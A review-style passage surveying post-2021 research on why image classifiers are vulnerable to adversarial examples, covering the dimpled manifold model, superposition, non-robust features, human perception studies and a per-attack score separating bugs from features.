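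The two sides still differed in emphasis. Ilyas and colleagues stressed that a network without bugs would still be vulnerable. Nakkiran's table supports just as strongly the claim that a network without useful non-robust features would still be vulnerable. With a budget of 8/255, the attack that avoids shared features fooled its target on 98.6% of images, almost as often as PGD did. If the ten other networks had learned most of the useful hidden patterns, then a defence that removed only those patterns would hardly have helped. Nothing in an ordinary PGD attack favours non-robust features over bugs, or bugs over features, and the exchange did not establish how much the attack uses each. Crawford and colleagues set out to measure this in 2026.

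## Since 2021: explanations from geometry and from how networks store features

The relabelling test was the strongest evidence for the feature account, because no version of the off-manifold account had predicted that a network trained on wrongly labelled photographs could learn to recognise ordinary ones. In 2021 Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel proposed a geometric explanation of that result in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. Their explanation does not assume that the perturbations contain anything that predicts a label.

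### A boundary that clings to the data

Shamir and colleagues trained a network on red and blue clusters of points arranged in a chessboard pattern on a horizontal sheet, halfway up a three-dimensional space. The network's decision boundary lay almost on the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. It did not separate the colours with vertical walls through the sheet, as one might expect. Unlike the flat, tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described, this one bends slightly to follow the data everywhere.

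In their explanation, an untrained network's boundary starts in a random position. Where it passes above a patch of the sheet that holds both colours, every point in the patch gets the same label, so about half the labels are wrong. Training pulls the boundary down only at the misclassified points. After a few passes through the data, this brings the boundary close to the sheet, a process Shamir and colleagues call clinging. Training then presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that each cluster ends up on the correct side.

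The dimples can stay shallow if the network's output changes steeply with height, because a point just above the boundary then already gets a confident label. The same steepness makes the network fragile, because an image at distance $\varepsilon$ from the boundary has to move only $2\varepsilon$ to get a confident wrong label. The move is roughly perpendicular to the sheet, so it looks like noise rather than the target class. On this view, adversarial training deepens the dimples and otherwise changes the boundary little, though the sharper bends can reduce accuracy somewhat.

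Shamir and colleagues saw the boundary cling to the manifold and then dimple when they trained a small network on data lying on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from the test images to the boundary. It fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This is consistent with their dimpled manifold model but only weakly supports it, because the distance was small from the start and would behave the same way if the boundary came close to each image without following the manifold in between.

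Kindermans and Staats did not set out to test this model, but their computer-drawn curves provide better evidence. They could estimate how far each image was from the true border between the classes. Most of the network's ordinary mistakes were hard cases, since 53% lay very close to that border, compared with 6% of all images. The images that a pixel attack could flip were no closer to the border than average. The network's boundary must therefore have run close to clear cases as well as doubtful ones, as a clinging boundary would.

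### Along the manifold and across it

For images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Small changes to an image's code show which directions in pixel space lie along the manifold near that image. There were 16 such directions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet.

Shamir and colleagues then ran PGD three ways: without restriction, with every step projected onto these directions, and with every step projected onto the remaining ones. The table gives the average $L_2$ size of the perturbations that changed the label. The last column is a baseline for the column before it.

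| Dataset | Unrestricted | Across the manifold | Along the manifold | Along, as a multiple of unrestricted | Multiple for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Adversarial examples along the manifold were several times further from the image than those found by an unrestricted search, but most of this gap follows from the number of dimensions. If a classifier is roughly linear near an image and its gradient points in a random direction, only a small part of the gradient lies along the manifold. A search confined to the manifold then has to go $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as far as an unrestricted one, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $k$ the number of manifold directions. The MNIST and ImageNet networks were more sensitive along the manifold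 than this calculation predicts, and only the CIFAR-10 network was less sensitive.

Shamir and colleagues also split ordinary PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part across it. The part along the manifold was small but meaningful. For example, it turned the grass blue in an attack that changed the classification from plane to ship. This part caused only 8% of the change in the class scores on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. For a linear classifier attacked along its gradient, each part's effect is proportional to its squared length, so a part this long would cause about 7%, 3% and 3% of the change. The small effects are therefore not separate evidence that networks prefer to use off-manifold directions.

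The autoencoders were also inaccurate. The average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its rebuilt version was 7.88, about 26 times the size of the perturbation that fooled the classifier. On ImageNet it was 38.8, or 260 times the perturbation size. These experiments count any detail the autoencoder discards as off-manifold, including faint patterns that predict the label. The results are therefore compatible with the feature account, though they do show that nearly all of the vulnerability lies outside the directions in which an image changes visibly.

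### Relabelling without non-robust features

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling result for two classes, cats and guacamoles. In this example, the manifold lies at height zero, and the network classifies inputs above its decision boundary as "cat" and inputs below it as "guacamole".

1. The first network trains on correctly labelled images. Its boundary ends up at height $-\varepsilon$ near the cats and $+\varepsilon$ near the guacamoles, so every image is on the right side.
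2. The attack moves each cat down to $-2\varepsilon$, where the network answers "guacamole", and each guacamole up to $+2\varepsilon$, where it answers "cat".
3. The moved images, with these wrong labels, become the training set of a second network. They form a warped sheet that dips to $-2\varepsilon$ at the cats and rises to $+2\varepsilon$ at the guacamoles.
4. The second network's boundary clings to the warped sheet. It then bends by $\varepsilon$ to put each image on the side of its new label. The moved cats have to be below it, so it rises to $-\varepsilon$ there. The moved guacamoles have to be above it, so it drops to $+\varepsilon$.

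The second boundary is now in the same place as the first. An ordinary cat at height zero is above it, so the second network correctly classifies it as a cat. The argument does not require the perturbation to look like a cat or to occur in natural pictures of cats.

The fourth step assumes that the second network's boundary stays close to the warped sheet, but a simpler boundary also fits its training data. Every image labelled "cat" is at $+2\varepsilon$ and every image labelled "guacamole" is at $-2\varepsilon$, so a flat boundary at height zero separates them perfectly. Ordinary images lie on that flat boundary, so a network that learned it would do no better than chance on them. The explanation therefore needs evidence that real networks learn the wavy boundary even when a flat one would also fit the training data.

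Having only two classes also makes the problem easier, because an image that is not a guacamole must be a cat. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and under the fixed rule the images labelled "plane" are all trucks. The geometric argument implies that a boundary separates an ordinary plane from its perturbed copy, which is labelled "car". It does not determine which of the nine other labels applies to the ordinary plane, since no training image near the ordinary planes is labelled "plane". The network of Ilyas and colleagues still classified 43.7% of test images correctly. The feature account explains this more easily, because the trucks labelled "plane" contain a pattern that real planes also have.

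Nakkiran's attack, which fools one network while ten others stay correct, is a harder test of the dimpled model. Like PGD, it moves each image across the attacked network's boundary, and the new labels are the same. All four steps therefore seem to apply, so the simple version of the model predicts that a network trained on the results will recover the original boundary and recognise ordinary photographs. In the experiment, however, such networks classified less than 3% of ordinary photographs correctly.

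A defender of the model could reply that a real image has thousands of directions across the manifold. PGD might use directions in which every network's output is steep, so that a new network easily learns from them, while Nakkiran's attack uses directions peculiar to one network. But the defender must then explain why separately trained networks share steep directions. If the explanation is that those directions separate the classes in natural images, it is the same as the feature account.

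The same gap prevents the model from explaining transfer, which Shamir and colleagues describe as the main open problem. They hope the shape of the manifold, which is the same for every network, will help solve it. The shared shape may explain why every network's boundary lies close to the images, but it does not explain why the same small step leads to "guacamole" in two networks.

Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. They suggest that the off-manifold dimensions correspond to non-robust features and the on-manifold ones to robust features, so that both accounts describe the same phenomenon. This works if "off-manifold" means outside the directions that an autoencoder captures, since natural images still vary a little there. But if the term means directions in which natural images do not vary at all, those directions cannot correspond to non-robust features, because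 a non-robust feature has to predict the label on natural data and a constant quantity cannot do that.

### Proofs for dimensions the data never use

Dimensions that the data doesn't use at all are the easiest to analyse mathematically. In 2023, Melamed and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, trained on data in a linear subspace. Training never changes the network's random initial weights along the unused dimensions, and the paper's theorems quantify the harm these weights cause.

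Let the input have $d$ dimensions, of which the data leave $\ell$ unused, and let $k$ of the neurons be active for a given input. With standard random starting weights, the network's gradient in the unused directions almost certainly has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay exactly in those directions and half the neurons were active, the lower bound on the gradient would be about 0.48. At that slope, cancelling an output of 5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence, takes a shift of about 10. That is more than thirty times the distance of 0.3 in the table, so the guaranteed gradient is far too small to explain real attacks on CIFAR-10, though the actual gradient may be much larger.

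A large gradient at one point does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope may change as the input moves away from that point. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that adversarial examples exist. They also show that a single direction works for every input in the subspace, though its sign and length may vary. The proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which they call a technical limitation. In the CIFAR-10 example, this condition allows at most eight hidden neurons.

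The universal direction is a sum of starting weights that training left unchanged, so the attack should not transfer to a network with different starting weights, as in the earlier one-coordinate example. The theorems also cover only data on flat subspaces and networks in which only the first layer is trained. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem, though their experiments with deeper networks show similar effects.

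The proofs confirm that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights can reduce the gradient in the unused directions. The penalty multiplies the leftover weights by $(1 - \eta\lambda)$ at every training step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. In an experiment on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights increased the distance to adversarial examples outside the subspace but made almost no difference within it.

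The penalty makes it hard to explain the fragility of ordinary image classifiers in this way. With a step size of 0.1, a penalty of 0.0005 and 50,000 steps, the leftover weights shrink to about 8% of their initial size. Penalties of this order are common in image classification, and the classifiers are still fragile, so directions in which photographs never vary are probably not the main cause.

### Slow learning where the data vary little

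*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) showed that with enough redundant dimensions, such as useless background pixels, adversarial perturbations can be arbitrarily small. Removing these dimensions should then make a network robust, but in practice it does not. Haldar, Xing and colleagues tried to explain why in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024). They count a direction as on-manifold if the data vary a lot along it, and as off-manifold if the data vary little, even if that off-manifold direction is useful.

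In one example, a classifier has to tell birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less but separates the two groups perfectly. A good classifier has to use both features.

Gradient descent learns the two directions at very different speeds. Its steps must be small enough not to overshoot in the direction where the data vary most, so it makes slow progress in the other direction. Haldar and colleagues prove for two kinds of linear model that the extra training time grows with $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$, the squared ratio of the standard deviations along and across the manifold. For standard deviations of 1 and 0.05, the squared ratio is 400. If the groups did not overlap in wing length, the classifier could ignore the beak and quickly become both accurate and robust.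 With a small overlap, the loss soon becomes low, but the boundary stays close to some of the data for a long time.

If the argument is right, a network should become more robust when training continues long after its accuracy has stopped rising. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 1,000 epochs, although the training loss was near zero after about 10. Accuracy under PGD kept rising, and it rose faster with a second-order optimizer, which adapts the step size to each direction. With that optimizer, it reached about 80% on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at a budget of 8/255 reached about 60% after 4,000 epochs of ordinary training, more than the 47% that an earlier paper had reported for adversarial training.

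These figures need a stronger test, because the main experiments used only PGD. A network that trains for hundreds of epochs at near-zero loss becomes extremely confident. Once the correct class's score exceeds the others by more than about 104, the other classes' probabilities round to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient that PGD follows can then vanish, which stalls the attack even if adversarial examples are nearby. An attack on the difference between the scores would avoid this problem and help show whether the networks were really robust. Networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, did not improve with longer training.

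The beak resembles a non-robust feature, since it predicts the label and varies little. But under this explanation the network is fragile because it has not finished learning the feature, while Ilyas and colleagues argue that a network is fragile because it has learned such features well. Both can be true in different cases. If the gap between the classes along a low-variance direction is wider than an attacker can cross, a fully trained classifier is safe. In Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian example, the gap was narrower, and even the best possible classifier was fragile.

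### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Geometric explanations concern where a boundary lies in the space of inputs. Research on the inside of networks has suggested a different cause, superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Here, a feature is any property of the input that a network represents internally, whether or not it predicts the label or is easy to reverse. A common hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles, but it can store many more features if their directions overlap.

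If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, of length 1, the layer's activation is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading out feature $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The second term is interference from the other features. Most features are absent from natural inputs, so the interference is small and the network can learn to ignore it, but an attacker can make it large. For example, suppose a feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.1. The readout of the first feature can then change by $0.1 + 100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.1$, compared with 0.1 without interference.

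Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, could cause adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the proposal with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when the features are rarer in the data. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which features were more or less rare, and attacked each with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability at the point where the networks stored features in pairs with opposite directions.

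Adversarial training also made the networks store fewer features for the same data, and it cut the average interference between features to about half that in ordinary networks. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

The first intervention does not fully isolate superposition. Changing the sparsity also changes the data and the number of features a network learns, which gives an attacker more features to work with. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should, if anything, have hidden the effect. The networks also reconstruct their input rather than classify it, so a successful attack increases the reconstruction error instead of producing a wrong label.

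Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a full-sized image classifier, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of existing ResNet18 networks, which had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at several strengths. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks, which they interpret as less superposition. A PGD attack raised the average number of active features in an ordinary network's last block of layers from 126 to 351.

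Both results have other possible explanations. A robust network may have dropped its non-robust features, as the feature account predicts. It would then have fewer features to store, so the drop in superposition would be a side effect of its robustness rather than the cause. Attacked images also differ from the data used to train the sparse autoencoder, which might need more features to describe any unfamiliar input. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that superposition may be only one of several causes.

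### Interference and transfer

Later work explains how interference could cause both wrong labels and transfer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task in which each input lists the amount of evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the most. The correct answer can be recomputed after a perturbation, which shows whether a change in the network's answer is an error. The network must pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

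For example, such a network might store four classes in two dimensions, with classes 1 and 3 in opposite directions along one axis and classes 2 and 4 in opposite directions along the other. If $x_i$ is the evidence for class $i$, the network's score is $x_1 - x_3$ for class 1 and $x_2 - x_4$ for class 2. An input with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.8$ and no other evidence gets scores of 1 and 0.8, so the network correctly chooses class 1. Raising $x_3$ to 0.25 only adds evidence for an unrelated class, but it lowers the score for class 1 to 0.75, so the network chooses class 2 even though class 1 still has the most evidence.

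A second network might store class 1 opposite class 4 and class 2 opposite class 3. The same perturbation would lower its score for class 2 to 0.55 and leave its score for class 1 unchanged, so the attack would not transfer. Transfer depends on whether the two networks arrange their features the same way.

Training data can force different networks to arrange their features in the same way. A network that stores two features in opposite directions makes errors whenever both are present, so training avoids this arrangement for features that often occur together. Stevinson and colleagues compared 45 pairs of networks, trained from different random starts, for each of three kinds of data. When the features were independent, the arrangements varied and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When features occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern of correlations covered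 all the features, the networks had nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

On the same task, Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best possible perturbation from a network's weights, and PGD found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Interference is therefore sufficient to cause adversarial examples but, as they stress, not necessary. Nakkiran had already shown this with black and white squares, since a network that only has to tell black from white does not need to store many features.

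The superposition explanation shares features of both accounts. As in the off-manifold account, the error comes from a shortcut in how the network stores features, and it would vanish if the network had enough dimensions to store them separately. The attacked input is also off the manifold, because it combines features that rarely occur together in natural data. As in the feature account, the perturbation consists of real features, and the data determine which attacks transfer. But a transferable perturbation need not predict its target class. In the four-class example, evidence for class 3 does not help predict class 2. If superposition is common in image classifiers, transfer is weaker evidence for non-robust features than it appeared in 2019.

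The relabelling results are compatible with superposition too. In the first four-class network, the best attack of a given length from class 1 to class 2 raises $x_2$ and $x_3$ and lowers $x_1$ and $x_4$, all by equal amounts. The changes to $x_1$ and $x_2$, which make up half of the squared length, shift real evidence from class 1 to class 2, so a new network could learn from them. The changes to $x_3$ and $x_4$ only exploit the arrangement. An attack that must leave other networks unaffected, like Nakkiran's, would have to rely on this second kind of change, from which a new network could learn little about class 2. Superposition could therefore explain why PGD's perturbations pass the relabelling test and Nakkiran's fail it, which the dimpled model could not.

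It is much less certain how much of real classifiers' vulnerability comes from interference. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Part of the high figure follows from the geometry, because a two-dimensional space has few directions in which to shift from one class to another. Narrowing the layer also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 89.3% to 58.7%.

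Without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The same kind of penalty made the networks of Melamed and colleagues more robust, so it may remove one weakness while adding another. At the weakest penalty, interference between the classes predicted little about the attacks. Superposition could still matter in earlier layers, where a network may store many more features than there are classes, but this is much harder to test because nobody knows in advance what those features are.

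## Since 2021: how real the non-robust features are, and how many attacks use them

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many non-robust features are small pieces of meaningful patterns rather than accidents of a dataset, even though they look like noise in isolation. For example, a network might recognise dogs partly by the fine texture of a dog's nose. The texture predicts the label well, but a search can add or erase it with a small change, and a faint copy of it on a picture of a truck means nothing to a person. Springer and colleagues call such a feature entangled with the robust feature it belongs to, here the shape of the whole dog.

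### Pieces of meaningful patterns

To test the idea, they trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the networks would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images filtered through an adversarially trained network, so that only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature came from unrelated patterns, the networks would do no better than chance.

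On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, a network trained with random targets classified 21% to 23% of the filtered images correctly. A network trained with fixed targets, which rule out leaked robust features, got 11% to 14%. This is only slightly above chance, although a network that had learned to match visible content to the wrong classes should score below 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the fixed-target network got 22% to 24%. Springer and colleagues use 11.1% as the guessing rate there, which is correct only if the nine classes are equally common in the test set.

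The result also depends on the filter. If the filtered images kept some non-robust patterns that match their labels, a network could use those patterns without any entanglement. Crawford and colleagues later found signs that filtered images do keep such patterns.

Springer and colleagues also used filtering to measure how much networks have in common. An ordinary network got 58.3% right on test images filtered through another ordinary network, but 79.9% on images filtered through a network adversarially trained with a tiny $L_2$ budget of 1/16. They infer that each ordinary network learns its own selection of fragments, while slightly more robust features are common to most networks. Consistent with this, their targeted attacks on an ordinary network rarely produced the intended class in networks of other architectures. Their attacks on a slightly robust network did so far more often, so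 the attacks that transfer best don't use the most fragile features.

### Whether people respond to small perturbations

If non-robust features are fragments of things people recognise, people might respond to them too, if only weakly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed 389 participants two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. One version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants could look for as long as they liked before choosing which picture was more cat-like or, in other rounds, more truck-like.

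With changes of at most two brightness levels, participants picked the matching picture on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A network that was not used to make the pictures picked it on 85.3%. The human effect is tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. Differences in sharpness or picture quality can't explain it, because participants gave different answers for the same pair of pictures depending on the question. Even at 16 levels, participants made few errors when naming the true class of a single perturbed picture.

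But these perturbations may also have contained faint traces of robust features. Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations from one type of network tended to follow the edges in the photograph, and that people found those pictures more convincing. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) had already linked features that people find meaningful to adversarial examples that carry real information about the target class.

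How much an adversarial perturbation changes what people see depends heavily on the network it was made against. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), people saw perturbed photographs for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal groups. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet50 did not move people towards the target group at all. Perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet50 led them to choose the target 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The $L_2$ budget was 30, which allows an average change of about 20 brightness levels per pixel value and is ten times what Ilyas and colleagues had used on similar images. A search against an adversarially trained network has to change robust features, which people can see, whereas most of what a search adds against an ordinary network is evidently not features of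 that kind.

Even a perturbation within a standard budget occasionally changes what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that was shown an image of a house after a change of at most 8/255. Most of the audience called it a road, as did the attacked classifier, which combines predictions made at several resolutions. The audience chose from a short list of classes, so this was more a demonstration than an experiment, but it suggests that some supposed errors at this budget may not be errors.

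Short lists of labels can also exaggerate agreement between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, had people label the pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, choosing from 48 labels, and about 90% of participants matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the agreement and found that the average participant matched the network on only 10% of the pictures, against 2% for guessing. When they then offered four labels that all shared an obvious trait with the picture, such as an orange curve, agreement was 28.5%, against 25% for guessing.

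### Useful for one kind of training

The networks in the 2019 relabelling tests learned from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They tried three such methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two altered copies of an image the same way; masked-image training, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion training, which trains it to remove added noise.

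They filtered the training images through an ordinary supervised network to make a non-robust set, and through an adversarially trained one to make a robust set. They used each method to train a network on each set, fitted a linear classifier on top using the same set, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. The relative usefulness of the features is this accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original images.

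On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across all four kinds of training, including supervised, was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised training, but 0.141 with diffusion and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training and not real features.

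The comparison is less even than it looks because the two sets were built differently. The images in the robust set could change without limit, so they came to look like their labels. The images in the non-robust CIFAR-10 set could change by only 0.5 in the $L_2$ norm, or about two brightness levels per pixel value, so they still looked like the random pictures they started from. Training on labels rewards a supervised network for using this faint pattern. But predicting a change of two levels barely lowers a masked-image network's loss, a diffusion network usually receives the pattern under much stronger noise, and contrastive learning trains a network to ignore small differences in colour. These three methods would probably miss a faint pattern however well it predicted the label.

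A second experiment is harder to explain in this way. Li and colleagues started from noise and used the networks that had learned without labels to make further non-robust sets. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after each kind of training on these sets.

| Source of the non-robust features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
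| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set worked best with the kind of training it came from. Although supervised training can use any pattern that predicts the labels, it reached only 18.7% on the set from the contrastive network, where contrastive training reached 60.0%. So the features seem specific to how a network learns.

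Attacks also transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between kinds of training, even when the architecture was the same. Some of that gap came from the choice of attack. An attack on the standard contrastive objective cut classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a simpler attack, which pushed the image's representation away from its original value, cut it to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss directly cut it to 0.8%.

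The features are still real in the sense that they meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a function of the image correlates with the label. That correlation exists in the photographs even if some training methods fail to pick it up. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to backdoors, meaningless patterns that an attacker plants in training data to trigger a chosen label. But networks that have learned non-robust features recognise many ordinary test photographs. A network that had learned only a backdoor would have to guess on these, because they don't contain the planted pattern.

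The features are more accurately described as narrow than unreal. Entanglement might explain why. If a dog can be recognised from many different fragments, each kind of training may lead a model to use different ones.

### A score for each attack

The relabelling test gives a single accuracy for a whole dataset of attacks. Crawford and colleagues designed a score for individual attacks. For each attacked network they trained four more with the same architecture and recipe but different random starts. If $\tilde f(x)$ is the average output of these four, the score for an attack that turns $x_{\text{src}}$ into $x_{\text{adv}}$ is

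$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[JS\left(\tilde f(x_1)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_2)\right)\right]}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are natural images of the original class and the target class. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two lists of class probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and largest when they have no class in common. The denominator corrects for the fact that more confident networks produce larger distances. A score near 1 points to features, and Crawford and colleagues take a score near 0 as the sign of a bug.

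Suppose the group classifies images as dog or cat, and gives the correct class a probability of 98% on natural images. With the usual definition of the distance, an attack that leaves the group evenly split scores about 0.55, while one that lowers its confidence in "dog" only to 90% scores about 0.16. Crawford and colleagues report the share of successful attacks that score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Even the loosest of these limits is a strict test for a bug, because an attack can score above 0.10 without changing the group's answer.

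They checked the score against two properties that attacks on real features should have. The first is that a new network can learn from the attacks. In the relabelling test, attacks made by Nakkiran's method, which do not transfer to other networks, gave an accuracy of only 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary PGD examples.

The second property concerns augmentation, the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes applied to images during training. A network learns features that survive these changes, so an attack that uses such features should survive them too. After random augmentation, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples kept theirs, while 85.7% of them went back to their true label.

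Features may not be the only reason for this large gap. PGD ran for 100 steps with a generous budget of 16/255 and no competing objective, so it probably pushed images far past the decision boundary. The non-transferring attack also had to keep the other networks' predictions correct, and may have stopped closer to the boundary, where a slight rotation is enough to undo it.

### The budget at which features take over

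Crawford and colleagues then scored ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at several $L_\infty$ budgets. The table gives the share of successful attacks that score below 0.10, with the network's accuracy under attack in brackets.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Training on a filtered "robust" set | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% (66.5%) | 27.8% (79.1%) | – | – |
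| 3/255 | 39.6% (3.7%) | 16.2% (7.5%) | 40.3% (42.2%) | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% (0.7%) | 3.8% (0.7%) | 30.9% (9.3%) | 42.8% (78.8%) |
| 8/255 | 0.2% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.6%) | 9.6% (2.0%) | 36.6% (61.6%) |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% (14.2%) |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% (1.4%) |

For the ordinary network, most successful attacks look like bugs at 1/255, but almost none do at 8/255. To find how large a change features alone need to fool a network, Crawford and colleagues ran a search that followed only the gradient of the four other networks and stopped once it fooled the attacked one. On average, this took a change of 0.013 per pixel value, or about three brightness levels, compared with about 13 levels against an adversarially trained network. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it took about five levels to fool an ordinary network, and the share of low-scoring attacks fell more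 slowly, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255.

The number of bugs rises at first, even though the percentages fall. The ordinary network was right on 94.1% of unperturbed images, so the attack at 1/255 fooled it on about 28% of all images, and low-scoring attacks account for about 18 of those percentage points. At 3/255 the attack fooled it on about 90% of all images, and low-scoring attacks account for about 36 points. The number of bugs drops only at larger budgets.

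It probably drops because PGD doesn't stop when the label changes. Any image whose label a bug can flip at 1/255 can be flipped the same way at 8/255, but PGD uses the rest of its budget to lower the loss further, and this adds patterns that other networks respond to. The 0.2% figure therefore describes what finished perturbations contain, not whether features were necessary to fool the network. Nakkiran's attack succeeded at the same budget without them.

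### Removing bugs and leaving features

If bugs and features are separate weaknesses, it should be possible to remove one without the other. Crawford and colleagues tried this with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also work well:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} L(w+\epsilon, x, y)\right]$$

The formula resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change is to the weights $w$ instead of the image. They had reason to expect an effect on bugs because, when they moved adversarial images in random directions, the loss for the target class rose steeply around low-scoring examples but changed about as gently around high-scoring ones as around natural images.

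At 1/255, sharpness-aware training raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the low-scoring share from 64.3% to 27.8%. If the new network was also about 94% accurate on unperturbed images, low-scoring attacks fooled it on about 4% of all images, down from 18%. Higher-scoring attacks fooled it on about 11%, close to the ordinary network's 10%. The smallest change that could fool it through shared features stayed at 0.013. These figures count against earlier researchers' suggestion that sharpness-aware training makes a network learn more robust features.

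However, Crawford and colleagues also used sharpness-aware training for the four comparison networks. If this training makes separately trained networks more alike, scores would rise even if the attacks were the same. That could explain part of the change in the shares, but not the gain in accuracy under attack.

Adversarial training affects both weaknesses. The attack fooled the adversarially trained network at 8/255 about as often as it fooled the ordinary network at 1/255. Of the successful attacks, 36.6% scored below 0.10 on the adversarially trained network, compared with 64.3% on the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network therefore still has bugs, but it has fewer at a given level of difficulty, and exposing them takes a much larger perturbation.

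### Why "robust" datasets give fragile networks

A network trained on filtered images is much less robust than an adversarially trained one, with 2.0% accuracy at 8/255 compared with 61.6%. This may be because the network learns robust features from the filtered images, but training on them doesn't remove bugs.

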